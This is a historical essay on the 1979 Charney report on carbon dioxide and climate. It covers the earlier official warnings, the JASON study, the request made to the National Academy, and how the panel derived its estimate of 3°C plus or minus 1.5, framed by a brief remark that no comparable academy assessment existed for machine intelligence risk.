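# The 1979 Charney Report and the Authority of National Academy Assessments, with the Missing Counterpart for Machine Intelligence

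## The Academy and the carbon dioxide question before 1979

The Charney report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), is a 22-page assessment of how much added carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July 1979 to prepare it for the US National Academy of Sciences. They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the surface by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

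Climate scientists still cite the report, mostly for that number. Many of its findings held up through thirty years of further research, according to a later review, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*. Neville Nicholls, in The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* (2019), called it the first comprehensive assessment of climate change due to carbon dioxide. That description is generous, since Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy board that oversaw the study, called it a preliminary report on one aspect of the issue in his foreword and wrote that it generally reaffirmed the conclusions of earlier studies. Yet people in government took the question more seriously afterwards, and in 1980 Congress ordered a comprehensive Academy study of it.

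Before the 2020s, no national academy produced a counterpart to the Charney report for machine intelligence risk (the possibility of severe, large-scale harm from highly capable AI systems, including loss of human control over them). To understand why, one first has to know what sort of document the report was and what it added to warnings the US government already had.

### The Academy, JASON and the work of assessment

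Congress founded the Academy through *An Act to Incorporate the National Academy of Sciences*, which Abraham Lincoln signed on 3 March 1863. The act requires the Academy to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a government department calls on it. The government covers the expenses, and the Academy may take no other payment. *About the National Academies*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, reports that in 1916 the Academy added the National Research Council, through which it carries out studies for government. "The Academy" usually means the two together. Typically, an official asks a question, and the Academy forms a temporary committee to answer it.

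JASON, whose study of carbon dioxide prompted the White House to consult the Academy, is a different kind of adviser. It is a group of mostly academic scientists, many of them physicists, who have advised the US government since about 1960, usually on defence. Around 20 physicists founded it on their own initiative, according to Nature's *JASON past present and future* (2017). SNAC's archival record, *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, describes the aim as keeping the government in touch with the talent that had built the atomic bomb. Members do most of their work in an annual summer study. Steven Aftergood, who follows government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in *The Secret History of the JASONs* (2006) that the group does not publicise its membership, closes its meetings and classifies most of its publications.

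Nature also drew a direct contrast with the Academy, which prefers unclassified work, does no research of its own, and can take years to produce a report. The Charney study was faster but otherwise fit this description.

In an assessment, a panel of experts judges what existing research shows, rather than doing new research, to inform people who must make a decision. JASON's members built a climate model, whereas Charney's group judged other people's models, including results not yet published. Its instructions were to identify the premises behind the current understanding of the question, judge quantitatively how adequate and uncertain that understanding was, and summarise it for policymakers. None of these tasks required the group to discover anything new.

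### How carbon dioxide warms the surface

Sunlight passes through the air and heats the ground and the oceans, which emit the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide is nearly transparent to visible light but absorbs infrared strongly and radiates part of it back down. When the air contains more carbon dioxide, less heat leaves for space than arrives from the sun, and the surface and lower atmosphere warm until the two match again. The Academy's panel pointed out in the National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977) that the name "greenhouse effect" is slightly misleading, because glass keeps a greenhouse warm mainly by stopping the warm air from rising.

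Climate scientists separate the direct effect of added carbon dioxide from the climate's responses to it. The direct effect, called radiative forcing and written ΔQ, is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, with everything else in the atmosphere held fixed. Physicists can calculate it from how the gas absorbs radiation, and can test those methods in a laboratory.

Feedbacks, the changes that warming causes and that then enlarge or reduce it, are harder to estimate. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which itself absorbs infrared. As snow and ice retreat, the darker land or sea beneath absorbs sunlight that they would have reflected. Clouds are especially difficult because more low cloud cools the surface by reflecting sunlight, while more high cirrus probably warms it. In 1979 nobody had cloud observations detailed enough to check how the models represented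 them.

The feedback parameter λ combines these responses into one number, the additional watts per square metre that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. If λ is small, the planet has to warm a lot before its energy budget balances.

Climate sensitivity is the rise in average surface temperature after carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the climate settles. The oceans absorb heat and can delay this warming for decades. Sensitivity has no date attached and does not depend on how much coal anyone burns, so it is not a forecast, and physicists can estimate it without first predicting the world economy.

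Researchers use general circulation models, three-dimensional computer simulations of the atmosphere built from physical equations, to work out many feedbacks at once. The models of the 1970s divided the air into boxes hundreds of kilometres across, stacked in several layers, and computed the flow of air, heat and moisture among them. Individual clouds are much smaller than these boxes, so the modellers had to represent them with rough rules.

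### Official warnings before 1979

*Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a survey of pollution by the President's Science Advisory Committee, gave the US government its first official warning about carbon dioxide, fourteen years before the Woods Hole meeting. President Lyndon Johnson had asked about pollution in general, which then meant detergents, sewage, smog and pesticides. One of the survey's eleven subpanels covered carbon dioxide. The oceanographer Roger Revelle chaired it, and its members included Charles David Keeling, whose instruments in Hawaii and at the South Pole had been measuring the gas since the late 1950s.

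Revelle's subpanel had strong evidence about carbon dioxide levels. Keeling's measurements showed that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose 1.36% between 1958 and 1963, and a comparison with fuel statistics showed that about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying in the air. The subpanel expected the amount in the air to increase by roughly 25% by 2000. It wrote that humanity was unwittingly conducting "a vast geophysical experiment".

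The subpanel could say much less about the climate. The best available calculation implied that a 25% increase in carbon dioxide could warm the surface by 0.6°C to 4°C, depending on how water vapour behaved, and that a doubling would have about three times the effect, or roughly 2°C to 12°C. The subpanel thought this calculation probably ran too high. It said it could not usefully predict the size or nature of the effects, but hoped that computer models would make this possible within two or three years. In its conclusions, it called for continued measurement and for research into counteracting the warming, for example by scattering reflective particles on the oceans at some $500 million a year, but did not suggest burning less fuel. Johnson's covering letter did not mention carbon dioxide.

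The hope about models was soon to be met. Two years later Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at the government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, published an estimate of 2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and by 1975 they had a three-dimensional model that showed more warming near the poles. Other scientists in those years worried about cooling, since average temperatures had fallen slightly since the 1940s and industrial haze reflects sunlight. Newspapers and magazines gave cooling a good deal of coverage, but it was a minority interest in the journals. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, searched the literature from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 papers pointing to warming, 20 neutral and 7 pointing to cooling. They counted a paper as "warming" even if it only estimated the effect of more carbon dioxide,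 so the tally is better evidence of what researchers were studying than of what they would have endorsed. Still, the idea of warming would have been familiar to anyone who read the journals in 1978.

The Academy also published its own report, *Energy and Climate*, in 1977, again with Revelle as chair. It grew out of an Academy board's 1974 plan for a series of geophysical studies, and six federal agencies supported the work. Most of the volume consists of separate essays, and according to the National Research Council's preface, the individual authors were responsible for them. Revelle and a supervising committee were responsible for the overview at the front.

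The overview set out four questions: how much carbon dioxide would accumulate, what it would do to the climate, what that would mean for people and nature, and what anyone could do about it. Its climate estimate came from Manabe and Wetherald's 1975 model, which gave 2–3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. If people burned most of the available coal, the concentration might reach four to eight times its pre-industrial level between 2150 and 2200, and the average temperature might rise by more than 6°C. The panel concluded that climate, rather than fuel supply, might be the main limit on fossil energy over the next few centuries. It asked for a worldwide research programme and new institutions to run it.

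The Energy Research and Development Administration, then the federal energy agency, had already gathered some 75 scientists in Miami Beach in March 1977 to discuss the carbon dioxide problem. Its successor, the Department of Energy, quoted *Energy and Climate* at the start of the executive summary of its research plan. *Physics Today* reported the 6°C figure in October, in Bennett's *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup* (1977).

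Even the best-known sentence of the Charney report had a forerunner. Suomi wrote in 1979 that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". The 1977 overview argued that if governments put off the decision until they felt the change in climate, then for all practical purposes "the die will already have been cast". Suomi had also sat on the 1977 panel, as had D. James Baker, one of the nine members of Charney's panel. Much the same people had given much the same warning two years earlier, under the same institution's name and with a more alarming temperature figure, so novelty cannot explain why the 1979 report mattered.

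### Four features of a comparable assessment

The form of the exercise did change between 1965 and 1979. The new form had four features: a formal request from someone with power to act, one answerable question, an agreed finding, and an issuing body of recognised standing. We can use the same features to decide whether a later report on any subject is of the same kind.

| | 1965 appendix | 1977 *Energy and Climate* | 1979 Charney report |
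|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The president asked about pollution in general | The Academy's own plan, with agency support | The White House science office asked about carbon dioxide and climate |
| Question | One of eleven pollution topics | Four, from fuel use to remedies | If the rise in carbon dioxide were known, how well could one project the climate? |
| Finding | Warming possible, size not yet predictable | 2–3°C per doubling, from a single model | Near 3°C per doubling, with a probable error of 1.5°C |
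| Issuing body | A White House advisory committee | The Academy | The Academy |

A request matters because whoever made it has to do something with the answer, even if they only file it. It also matters that the question is narrow, because a panel can then finish it. In his foreword, Suomi listed what a complete assessment would have to cover, including future fuel use, deforestation and the effect on societies not yet born, and then set nearly all of it aside. Charney's group did not try to predict human society because it did not consider itself competent to do so.

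A consensus estimate is a figure or range that a panel agrees to endorse, however much its members' individual views differ. It gives officials a finding to quote, and the standing of the issuing body lets people who cannot check the physics rely on it.

The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) later gave the list some support. It compared eight assessments and attributed much of the success of the Arctic and ozone assessments to a well-defined mandate and steady backing from those who requested them. The same National Academies committee observed that assessments confined to describing the natural world can appear credible more easily, because they can leave out costs, benefits and attitudes to risk. The Academy has a large stake in assessments of this kind, so its judgement of them should carry less weight, though the reasoning is sound regardless of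 its source.

The comparison between the 1977 and 1979 reports is the most informative because the same body issued both. But the request, the question and the finding all changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of them gave the 1979 report more influence. The circumstances had also changed. By 1979 a second team of modellers, at NASA, had results that Charney's group could compare with Manabe's, JASON had made its own calculation, and the Carter administration was looking to coal to replace imported oil. A third warning may also have more effect than a first. In *CO2 Newsletter* (1979), a small publication he edited, William Barbat wrote that the report had moved carbon dioxide a step closer to US energy policy. The first thing he told his readers about its origin was that the president's science adviser had asked for it.

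## The JASON study and the request to the Academy

Eleven members of JASON wrote the study that prompted the White House to consult the Academy. In *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979) expected carbon dioxide in the air to double by about 2035 and to warm the Earth's surface by an average of 2.4°C. Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist, chaired the group, which worked on the question at JASON's 1978 summer study. Henry Abarbanel, a physicist, built the group's climate model. Another author, the physicist William Nierenberg, sat on the Academy board that would oversee Charney's panel.

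Few of the eleven were climate specialists. They thanked the researchers who had briefed them, including the climate modeller Stephen Schneider, and wrote that each adviser's knowledge of the field "far exceeds" their own. As physicists, they had hoped to show that biology did not matter to the problem, but biologists persuaded them that it did.

The date of 2035 assumes that fossil fuel use would keep growing by 4.3% a year, as it had for three decades, and that half of the carbon would stay in the air. MacDonald thought this growth rate was probably an upper limit. If growth slowed after 2000, doubling would come between 2040 and 2060. The assumption that half would stay in the air was shaky, because nobody could say exactly where the other half went. MacDonald's co-author Malvin Ruderman calculated how much carbon cold water could carry down as it sank near Antarctica and in the Norwegian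 Sea. By his figures, about 80% of the added gas should have stayed in the air.

### A climate model averaged by latitude

Abarbanel's model has one temperature for each latitude and contains no continents, weather or seasons. At each latitude, the absorbed sunlight has to balance the infrared that escapes to space and the heat that winds and currents carry in or out. Abarbanel wrote the escaping infrared as A + BT, where T is the surface temperature in degrees Celsius. For today's climate he set A at 211.2 watts per square metre and B at 1.55 watts per square metre per degree.

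Ice covers every latitude colder than −10°C, which in today's climate means everything poleward of about 72°. It absorbs 38% of the sunlight that reaches it, compared with roughly 70% for the rest of the planet. A single constant determines how easily heat moves towards the poles. Abarbanel adjusted this constant until the edge of the ice was in the right place, then kept it fixed and doubled the carbon dioxide.

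The equator warmed by 0.7°C and the poles by 10 to 12°C. The poles warmed so much because the ice edge retreated to the pole, and the darker surface absorbed more sunlight. A longer follow-up, *The Long Term Impacts of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Levels* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1980), explained that these figures describe a world whose ice caps have completely melted. It said that ice sheets might take from a few hundred years to many thousands to break up, so the polar figures were not a forecast for 2035.

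JASON's 1979 abstract listed "fundamental weaknesses" in the model, including an inadequate treatment of how clouds reflect sunlight and the neglect of differences between the northern and southern hemispheres. Individual authors were harsher in their own chapters. Oscar Rothaus pointed out that modellers had fitted the heat-transport constant to today's climate. He wrote that predictions from such a model were "highly suspect" unless someone could show that the constant would stay the same in a different climate. Nierenberg varied A and B in a similar model and found that cutting the escaping infrared by about half a percent was enough to melt all the ice. He reasoned that if the model had any validity, some process in the real climate must damp such changes. Joseph Chamberlain thought that the response of water, as vapour, cloud and ice, might well dominate the outcome, in which case "we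 do not even know the algebraic sign of the change".

### How a wrong forcing can give an ordinary answer

JASON also estimated the warming from radiation alone, ignoring the movement of heat between latitudes. Chamberlain treated the atmosphere as "grey", absorbing all infrared wavelengths equally, and got 2.8°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. John Vesecky divided the infrared into nine bands, with different gases absorbing in each, and got 3.8°C.

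Vesecky believed his own figure was too high. For simplicity, he had left out water vapour, which in two of the bands absorbs some of the infrared that carbon dioxide would otherwise absorb. When he ignored the carbon dioxide in those bands instead, the warming fell to 1.4°C, which he considered too low. He expected a better calculation to give about 3°C, and in the 1980 follow-up the nine-band result came down to agree with Chamberlain's 2.8°C.

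Charney and colleagues criticised JASON's radiative forcing for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they gave as 6 to 8 watts per square metre and judged 1.5 to 2 times too large. That puts the proper value at about 4. In Vesecky's calculation, doubling the carbon dioxide with the surface temperature held fixed reduced the infrared escaping to space from 249 to 241 watts per square metre, a drop of 8, which is within the range they criticised. The surface had to warm by 3.8°C to make up the loss.

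The feedback parameter λ is the forcing divided by the warming, here about 2 watts per square metre per degree. With the same λ and a forcing of 4 watts per square metre, Vesecky would have found a warming of only 2°C.

The 2.4°C result does not depend on this figure. Abarbanel represented doubled carbon dioxide by lowering A from 211.2 to 207.7 and B from 1.55 to 1.524. At an average surface temperature of 15°C, this reduces the escaping infrared by 3.9 watts per square metre, almost exactly the forcing the Charney group preferred. Dividing 3.9 by the new B gives about 2.5°C, close to the 2.4°C JASON printed.

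| JASON calculation | Forcing for a doubling (W/m²) | λ (W/m² per °C) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey atmosphere (Chamberlain) | about 9 | about 3.3 | 2.8°C |
| Nine bands (Vesecky) | about 8 | about 2 | 3.8°C |
| Latitude model (Abarbanel) | about 3.9 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.4°C |

JASON stated only the nine-band forcing, and the other two follow from its formulas. The largest forcing in the table is more than twice the smallest, yet all three warming estimates fall within the 1.5 to 5°C range that JASON cited from Schneider's review of other models. Chamberlain's calculation shows most clearly how this can happen. He overstated the forcing, which raised his estimate, but he also held water vapour constant, which lowered it by leaving out a feedback that other modellers expected to increase the warming.

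Abarbanel's forcing was puzzlingly close to the accepted value, given that his method relied on Chamberlain's. In the grey calculation, doubling carbon dioxide raises the atmosphere's opacity to infrared by 0.081. Chamberlain noted that, with A at 211.2 and B at 1.55, a given rise in opacity would produce about twice the warming he had calculated. The latitude model should therefore have given nearly 6°C of warming.

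Abarbanel's constants correspond to a rise in opacity of only 0.035. Chamberlain's formula gives that number if one multiplies his coefficient, 0.117, by the base-ten logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. JASON did not print this step, so a slip is only a guess, and there may have been a good reason for the smaller value. But if it was a slip, a second error offset the effect of the first on JASON's headline number.

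Vesecky argued that an estimate of about 3°C was more credible because he and Chamberlain had reached similar results by quite different methods. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because both overestimated the forcing by about a factor of two. Someone had to check the forcing and the feedbacks separately to find that error.

### What JASON advised

MacDonald concluded in his overview that if fossil fuel use kept growing by 1 to 3% a year, the climate would very probably change in the second half of the twenty-first century. He called the amplified warming at the poles perhaps the most ominous feature. The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level and would raise the oceans by about 5 metres if it melted completely. He described the overall effect on people as unknown but "unlikely to be wholly favorable".

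Yet the overview recommended no change in energy policy. MacDonald observed that a large shift to nuclear or solar power would postpone the warming, but asked only for a comprehensive research effort and continued attention from policymakers.

*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes JASON as going further and advising that it was "not the proper moment" for far-reaching action to limit the effects of carbon dioxide. The article cites the April 1979 report for this, but the sentence is not in the report's abstract or conclusions and may come from another JASON document. Nicolas Nierenberg, the first author, is William Nierenberg's son, and the article defends his father's later work for the Academy against the charge that it played down the danger. Still, the advice is consistent with the 1979 report's recommendations.

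JASON was much more specific about research. In May 1978 the Department of Energy had published a plan for studying carbon dioxide, and JASON devoted a chapter to criticising it. They called the document a useful compendium of possible projects but hardly a plan, since it gave no overall sense of priority. They wanted the department to find out first whether forests and soils were adding carbon to the air or removing it. They also wanted the programme moved out of the department's environment office, which had too many day-to-day problems to oversee years of basic research.

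### Who commissioned the JASON study

The title page of the 1979 report *Long term impact of atmospheric carbon dioxide on climate* states that JASON prepared it for the Department of Energy and gives a contract number. The report's federal catalogue entry lists the same contract. On this evidence, the department paid for the study.

Nierenberg and colleagues write that JASON's first climate study had no sponsor. They say, drawing on Ann Finkbeiner's history of JASON, that several members became interested in climate and convened a two-day meeting in spring 1977 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado. Barbat, however, cites an unpublished Department of Energy report by JASON, with MacDonald as chairman, dated 1 July 1977. The department did not yet exist then, so at least the label is wrong.

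These accounts are compatible if the members started on their own in 1977 and the department was paying by the 1978 summer study. The chapter on the research plan looks like something a sponsor would ask for, and by August 1980 *The Carbon Dioxide Problem* (Abarbanel, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1980), a separate JASON report, had covered the department's programme. The order of events slightly affects how one reads the warning, because if JASON's members chose the subject themselves, nobody in government had yet asked whether carbon dioxide was dangerous.

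### How the request reached the Academy

Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, sought out MacDonald in the spring of 1979, and together they took the case to officials in Washington, including Frank Press, a geophysicist who was President Carter's science adviser and headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On 22 May 1979 Press wrote to Philip Handler, the president of the Academy, to ask for a review.

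Nierenberg and colleagues instead begin the story with an article that MacDonald wrote for the *Washington Post* in 1979, attacking subsidies for synthetic fuels. These are liquid fuels and gas made from coal, and JASON estimated that they release 3 to 4 billion tonnes of carbon for the same heat that coal provides with 2.5 billion and oil with 2 billion. The article caught the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, whom the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had recently warned about carbon dioxide. Ribicoff asked Handler for scientific guidance, and Robert White, the chairman of the National Research Council, thought the matter urgent enough to contact Charney directly. In their account, the White House became involved only afterwards, when it asked for a follow-up study before its staff had examined the Charney report.

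The panel's preface supports the view that the request came from Press. Charney and colleagues wrote that the Academy's president had convened them because the head of Press's office had asked for a study, and they did not mention a senator. They wrote this within months of the event, whereas Nierenberg and colleagues rely on an article Pomerance published years later for their account of Ribicoff's part. Press also spoke for part of the executive branch, and the Academy's founding act obliges it to answer government departments, not individual members of Congress. Ribicoff may well have made his request, and it would have shown Handler that Congress was interested too, but the request the Academy recorded was Press's.

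However, Academy staff were already writing to Charney on 9 May, thirteen days before the date on Press's letter. Ribicoff's request could explain this if it came first. But if MacDonald's article was a response to Carter's $88 billion synthetic fuel plan, which Carter announced only in July, the senator acted too late to have started anything in May. (Congress had been considering a synthetic fuels bill since April, so the article may have appeared earlier.) A simpler explanation is that Press or his staff had already approached the Academy informally, and the letter of 22 May made the arrangement official. Charney, who was a member of the Academy's Climate Research Board according to Nierenberg and colleagues, arranged for his group to meet at the end of the board's summer meeting, so invitations had to start going out well before July.

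### Why the White House wanted a second opinion

Government officials would listen to JASON because they knew and trusted its members. The group had advised the government on defence for nearly two decades, and was still advising it in 2017, when it reported on artificial intelligence. Officials could not easily dismiss a warning from its members as the opinion of an environmental group, which is presumably why Pomerance wanted MacDonald beside him.

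The same reputation carried little weight with climate scientists. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, mainstream researchers thought JASON's "little physics project" too simple and regarded climate as their own territory. Some of this was no doubt professional jealousy, but the researchers had a point. MacDonald and colleagues had not discovered the danger, and their estimate was not notably different from the 2.9°C already given by Manabe and Wetherald's general circulation model, which they cited. Their own model left out much of what that one included.

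JASON had also taken a side in a dispute about method. Its members doubted that general circulation models were the best approach, because the models' complexity might "hide the underlying physics" and their numerical methods might distort long simulations. They wanted more work on models of intermediate complexity. The people running the large models disagreed. An official with no training in the subject could not tell which side was right, and JASON, as a party to the dispute, could hardly settle it.

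Press had practical reasons to want the matter settled. The administration was counting on coal, and he later objected to what he considered alarm about carbon dioxide. His office asked the Academy for an "independent critical assessment" of the existing studies and how certain their results were, not for another calculation like JASON's.

The Academy took the panel's independence seriously, but the separation was incomplete. None of the eleven people who wrote JASON's report served on Charney's panel, although Nierenberg sat on the board above it. Suomi wrote in his foreword that the board had looked beyond its own members in the hope of finding unbiased viewpoints. But the field was small. Cecil Leith belonged to both the board and the panel, and Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist on the panel, was on the distribution list for JASON's report.

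## How the Charney group arrived at 3°C, plus or minus 1.5

Charney's panel estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide in two ways. A short calculation from physical principles gave 1.6 to 4.5°C, with 2.4°C as the likely value. A comparison of five runs from two families of general circulation models gave 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C, and the panel adopted this result. Both ranges depend on error allowances that the panel chose by judgement, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

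### Narrowing the charge

The panel set aside the future of human society and left most of the carbon cycle to an international review that Bolin, one of its members, had just helped to edit. It reported briefly that carbon dioxide had risen from 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979. If fuel use kept growing by about 4% a year, the concentration would double by about 2030. At 2% growth, it would double 15 to 20 years later, and with no growth, not until well into the twenty-second century.

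The panel could not narrow that spread of dates, so it took the doubling as given and asked how much the surface would eventually warm. Its members were well suited to this question. Arakawa and Leith had built early computer models of the atmosphere, Goody was an authority on how air absorbs radiation, and Baker, Stommel and Wunsch were oceanographers. Spencer Weart, in his history of climate models for the American Institute of Physics, describes the panel as respected experts who had been distant from the recent climate debates. But Arakawa, who examined the model results for the panel, had devised the method for computing air flow that one of the two modelling groups used.

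James Hansen, who led that group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, has mixed feelings about the narrowing. In *Charney's Puzzle*, a draft book chapter, Hansen (2024) argues that the charge was "a license to provide broad advice on energy policy". He asks whether the panel owed the government stronger and clearer advice, given the Carter administration's energy policies.

The charge hardly supports so broad a reading. The panel was to summarize what scientists understood about carbon dioxide and climate, and its nine meteorologists, physicists and oceanographers had no special standing to compare coal with nuclear power. Hansen himself calls Charney's choice of question "ingenious". To project the temperature decade by decade, Charney would have needed to know how quickly the oceans take up heat, and Hansen thinks the panel's estimates would soon have been wrong. Charney also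 held the ice sheets fixed, so he did not have to guess how fast they would melt.

### The calculation from physical principles

The panel divided the radiative forcing by the feedback parameter to get the warming:

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

For doubled carbon dioxide, ΔQ is about 4 watts per square metre. The panel was fairly confident that this was right to within 25%, because several methods gave the same value and agreed with laboratory measurements. The panel attributed JASON's larger forcing to a crude calculation.

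λ is simplest to calculate for a planet on which only the temperature changes. Each square metre of a warm body radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is its absolute temperature and σ is a physical constant, so each extra degree adds about 4σT³. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at about −19°C, or 254 kelvin, which makes 4σT³ equal to 3.7 watts per square metre per degree. The panel rounded this to 4, so the planet would have to warm by 4/4 = 1°C to radiate away the extra 4 watts per square metre.

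Water vapour roughly doubles this figure. The panel assumed that relative humidity (the amount of vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold) stays constant as the climate warms. The amount of vapour then rises with the temperature, and it absorbs more infrared and a little more sunlight. For each degree of warming, the Earth sheds only about 2 additional watts per square metre instead of 4, which halves λ and doubles the warming to 2°C.

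Researchers had already obtained a λ of 2.0 from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. These models assumed that relative humidity, clouds and the rate at which air cools with height stayed the same, though any of them might change on a warmer Earth. The panel therefore allowed an error of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Melting snow and ice lower λ further. Published estimates of this effect ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and the panel took 0.3 as the likely value. Subtracting 0.3 from 2.0 gives 1.7, and the panel put the error at ±0.8.

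| What the calculation includes | λ (W/m² per °C) | Warming for ΔQ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 4 | 1°C |
| Water vapour | 2 | 2°C |
| Water vapour, snow and ice | 1.7 | 2.4°C |
| The same, with λ at the top of its range | 2.5 | 1.6°C |
| The same, with λ at the bottom of its range | 0.9 | 4.4°C (the panel printed 4.5) |

The warming is calculated by dividing by λ, so equal errors in λ in either direction change the result by unequal amounts. Raising λ by 0.8 lowers the estimate of 2.4°C by 0.8°C, whereas lowering λ by 0.8 raises it by about 2°C. When λ is already small, the planet sheds little extra energy for each degree of warming, so it must warm much more to make up for a further small drop in λ. As λ approaches zero, the warming grows without limit. Even if the uncertainty about the feedbacks is symmetric, the range of possible warming therefore extends further above the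 likely value than below it.

The panel did not show how it arrived at ±0.8. With both sources of error at their extremes, λ could have been as low as 0.6 and the warming as high as 6.7°C. Presumably the panel thought that combination unlikely. It also left the 25% uncertainty in ΔQ out of the range. With ΔQ at 5 and λ at 0.9, the warming would be 5.6°C, and with ΔQ at 3 and λ at 2.5 it would be 1.2°C. Thus 4.5°C is a reasonable upper figure, but the warming could exceed it.

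The ±0.5 is just as hard to trace. Sandrine Bony and other climate scientists reviewed the report some thirty years later and could not tell where the figure came from. They suspected that the panel may have wanted the simple calculation to be consistent with the general circulation models. If so, the panel partly created the match between 1.6 to 4.5°C and 1.5 to 4.5°C.

The Charney group's central values have held up well despite this history. Bony and colleagues compared them with the figures in the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. For water vapour, the Charney group's value was 2.0 and the IPCC's was 1.8. For snow and ice, the values were 0.3 and 0.26.

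### Five runs from two groups

A single column of air has no winds, continents or moving clouds, so the panel relied mainly on general circulation models for its estimate. It had three runs from Manabe's group at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, which it labelled M1 to M3, and two from Hansen's group, H1 and H2. The groups had built their models independently. The panel also saw results from the British Meteorological Office but set them aside, because the British modellers had fixed sea surface temperature in advance, and the panel was trying to estimate surface temperature.

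| Run | How the panel obtained it | Geography | Seasons | Clouds can change | Warming for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Journal article, 1975 | Simplified | No | No | about 3°C |
| M2 | Manuscript not yet in print | Simplified | No | Yes | about 3°C |
| M3 | Personal communication | Realistic | Yes | No | about 2°C |
| H1 | Research proposal | Realistic | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C |
| H2 | Personal communication | Realistic | No | Yes | 3.9°C |

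Of the model results the panel used, only M1 had been published, so an outsider in 1979 could not have checked most of the evidence behind the panel's number and had to trust that the nine members had examined it properly.

The M3 figure became the basis for the lower end of the range, but Manabe's group had run M3 with carbon dioxide quadrupled, not doubled. The panel halved the resulting warming because in M2, which the group had run both ways, doubling produced about half the warming of quadrupling. In a note, the panel conceded that the snow and ice feedback might not scale proportionally, since quadrupled carbon dioxide melted all of M3's Arctic ice in summer.

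M3 warmed a degree less than M1 and M2, partly because it covered the whole globe. The other two runs covered a wedge of one hemisphere that stretched a third of the way round the world and was half land and half ocean. The southern hemisphere has much less land where retreating snow can amplify warming, and the models produced no such feedback over Antarctica.

The panel looked for known faults in each family of models and asked which way they would push the answer, instead of simply averaging the five results. One fault was in how the models represented cumulus convection, the rising columns of warm, moist air that form tall clouds. In Manabe's models, these columns rose only where a layer was both saturated and unstable, so too little moisture reached the upper atmosphere. Hansen's models let the columns rise through drier and more stable layers, but left out the mixing with surrounding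 air that happens in real columns, so they carried moisture too high. Water vapour and cloud at high altitude trap infrared, so Manabe's models probably underestimated the warming and Hansen's probably overestimated it.

Hansen supplied a partial test in which modellers put Manabe's convection scheme into a version of Hansen's model with fixed sea temperatures. Appreciably less water vapour and cloud reached the upper levels.

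The position of the snow line supported the same conclusion. It was too close to the equator in H1, leaving too much snow and ice to melt, and too close to the pole in M1 and M2, leaving too little. The panel concluded that Manabe's models gave a lower bound and Hansen's an upper one. But the snow argument for the lower bound was based on M1 and M2, which had given 3°C. The bound of 2°C came from M3, for which the panel had only the argument about convection.

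The panel took its initial upper bound of 3.5°C from H1, which it considered the more realistic of Hansen's two runs, rather than using the 3.9°C from H2. It then widened the range from 2–3.5°C to 1.5–4.5°C. It lowered the bottom by only 0.5°C because it had found no evidence that changes in low or middle cloud would counteract much of the warming, and raised the top by 1°C because high cloud was so uncertain. The panel called the two bounds "at best informed guesses".

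The midpoint of 2 and 3.5°C is 2.75°C, but the panel widened the range by unequal margins, which centered it on 3°C. The panel never explained separately why it chose 3°C as the most probable value.

### Manabe's recollection

Manabe remembered a simpler procedure, which Richard Kerr reported in *Science* in 2004 in "Three Degrees of Consensus". On the first day, Manabe told the panel that his model warmed by 2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The next day, Hansen reported 4°C. According to Manabe, Charney chose half a degree as a not unreasonable margin of error, subtracted it from the lower number and added it to the higher one.

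This version is now standard among climate scientists. In *Climate sensitivity*, a 2006 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt gave the same arithmetic, with 3°C as the average of 2 and 4. Another post on the blog concluded that the range "stood on rather shaky grounds". Neither post adds an independent first-hand account. Weart also writes that the panel split the difference between 2 and 4, as a "rough-and-ready compromise".

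The two accounts give different reasons for the same endpoints, since 3.5 + 1 and 4 + 0.5 are both 4.5. Only the panel's text, from 1979, gives a physical justification for each margin. Manabe was speaking some twenty-five years later about a panel he had briefed but did not belong to, yet his story is quite believable. The members kept consulting one another for weeks after the meeting, which gave them time to work out a defence of a range that Charney had first proposed on the spot. Choosing H1 over H2 and then adding a larger margin at the top does look a little like reasoning towards a number already proposed.

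Even if that is what happened, a justification supplied afterwards can still be good. The points about convection and the snow line were specific, and other modellers could test them. Bony and colleagues regard this attention to the faults of individual models as one of the report's strengths. They add that this has become harder, because a modern comparison may involve 40 models and nobody can easily trace each one's errors to their causes.

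### What "probable error" could mean

In its summary, the panel put the most probable warming "near 3°C with a probable error of ±1.5°C". In statistics, a "probable error" is the distance on either side of an estimate within which the true value has an even chance of lying. On this reading, the warming had a 50% chance of being between 1.5 and 4.5°C.

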